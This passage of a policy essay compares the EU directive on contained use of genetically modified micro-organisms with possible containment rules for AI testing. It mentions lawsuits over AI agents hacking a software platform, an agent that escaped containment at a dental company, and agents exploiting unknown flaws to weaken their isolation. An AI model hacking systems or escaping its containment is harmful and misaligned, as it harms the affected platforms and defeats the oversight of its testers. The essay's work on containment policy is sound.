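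Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the exchange of documents before trial might also give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and in September its attorney general cited the agents' attacks when he asked for a temporary injunction. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), he wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails that a third party has approved. All three cases are civil, so none will decide how criminal intent applies to an agent.

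### Contained use of micro-organisms

EU Directive 2009/41/EC governs work with genetically modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria altered to produce insulin. It defines "contained use" as an activity for which the user takes "specific containment measures" to limit the organisms' contact with the general population and the environment, and to give both a high level of safety. The measures must match the risk, which the user assesses before starting, but they do not have to prevent all contact.

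The Directive has four classes of activity, each with a corresponding level of containment. The examples here are for ordinary laboratories.

| Class | Risk | Examples of what the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Basic precautions, without restricted access |
| 2 | Low | Restricted access |
| 3 | Moderate | Restricted access, a separate laboratory suite and filters on the air going out |
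| 4 | High | All of these, an entrance through an airlock and filters on the air coming in |

Class 3 and 4 work cannot begin until a public authority has consented. If it is unclear which class applies, the laboratory must use the stricter measures unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for weaker ones. An AI standard could use the same approach. An agent that summarises public documents might need little more than a container, while a hacking test with the safeguards off would need the strictest isolation. Because the class depends on the activity, the same model could fall into different classes for different tasks.

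The Directive also has a useful term for failure, an "accident", which it defines as a significant and unintended release that could present an immediate or delayed hazard to health or the environment. The user must report an accident immediately, even if nobody has fallen ill. The dental company's case would probably qualify under an AI version, since the agent escaped and could have done more harm. "Significant" would need a threshold, as it does in the US agencies' definition of a control incident.

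Work without containment measures falls under a separate directive on "deliberate release", which requires consent and its own risk assessment. An AI version of that category would suit tests on the open internet, such as UK AISI's.

Someone has to enforce containment rules, even for viruses. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near Pirbright in England, where a public institute and a vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains. The organisations had disagreed about who was responsible for maintaining a key section of pipe. Similarly, nobody had made sure that Irregular's network matched Anthropic's prompt.

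The biggest obstacle to copying the Directive is that AI has no agreed risk classes. Microbiologists can often classify a new strain from what they know about its parent organism and the genes they have added. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody can predict, and finding out what it can do is often the purpose of the test. The laboratory therefore has to choose the containment before it knows the model's risk class. In 2023, Anthropic based its safety levels loosely on biosafety levels, but other companies use different scales.

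Biologists can reduce the danger by weakening the organism. Some common laboratory strains of *E. coli*, for example, survive poorly outside the laboratory. A model's trained refusals and safety classifiers play a roughly similar role, but when testers remove them, containment depends entirely on the physical barriers.

An agent can also look for gaps in its containment. A bacterium may drift through a torn filter, but it can't plan its escape around the maintenance schedule. An agent that can find an unknown flaw in a download service may reduce class 4 containment to class 2 without anyone touching the equipment. The Directive requires users to review their containment measures regularly, and at once if they have reason to think the measures are no longer adequate. For AI, each new model and each new flaw that an agent found would be such a reason.
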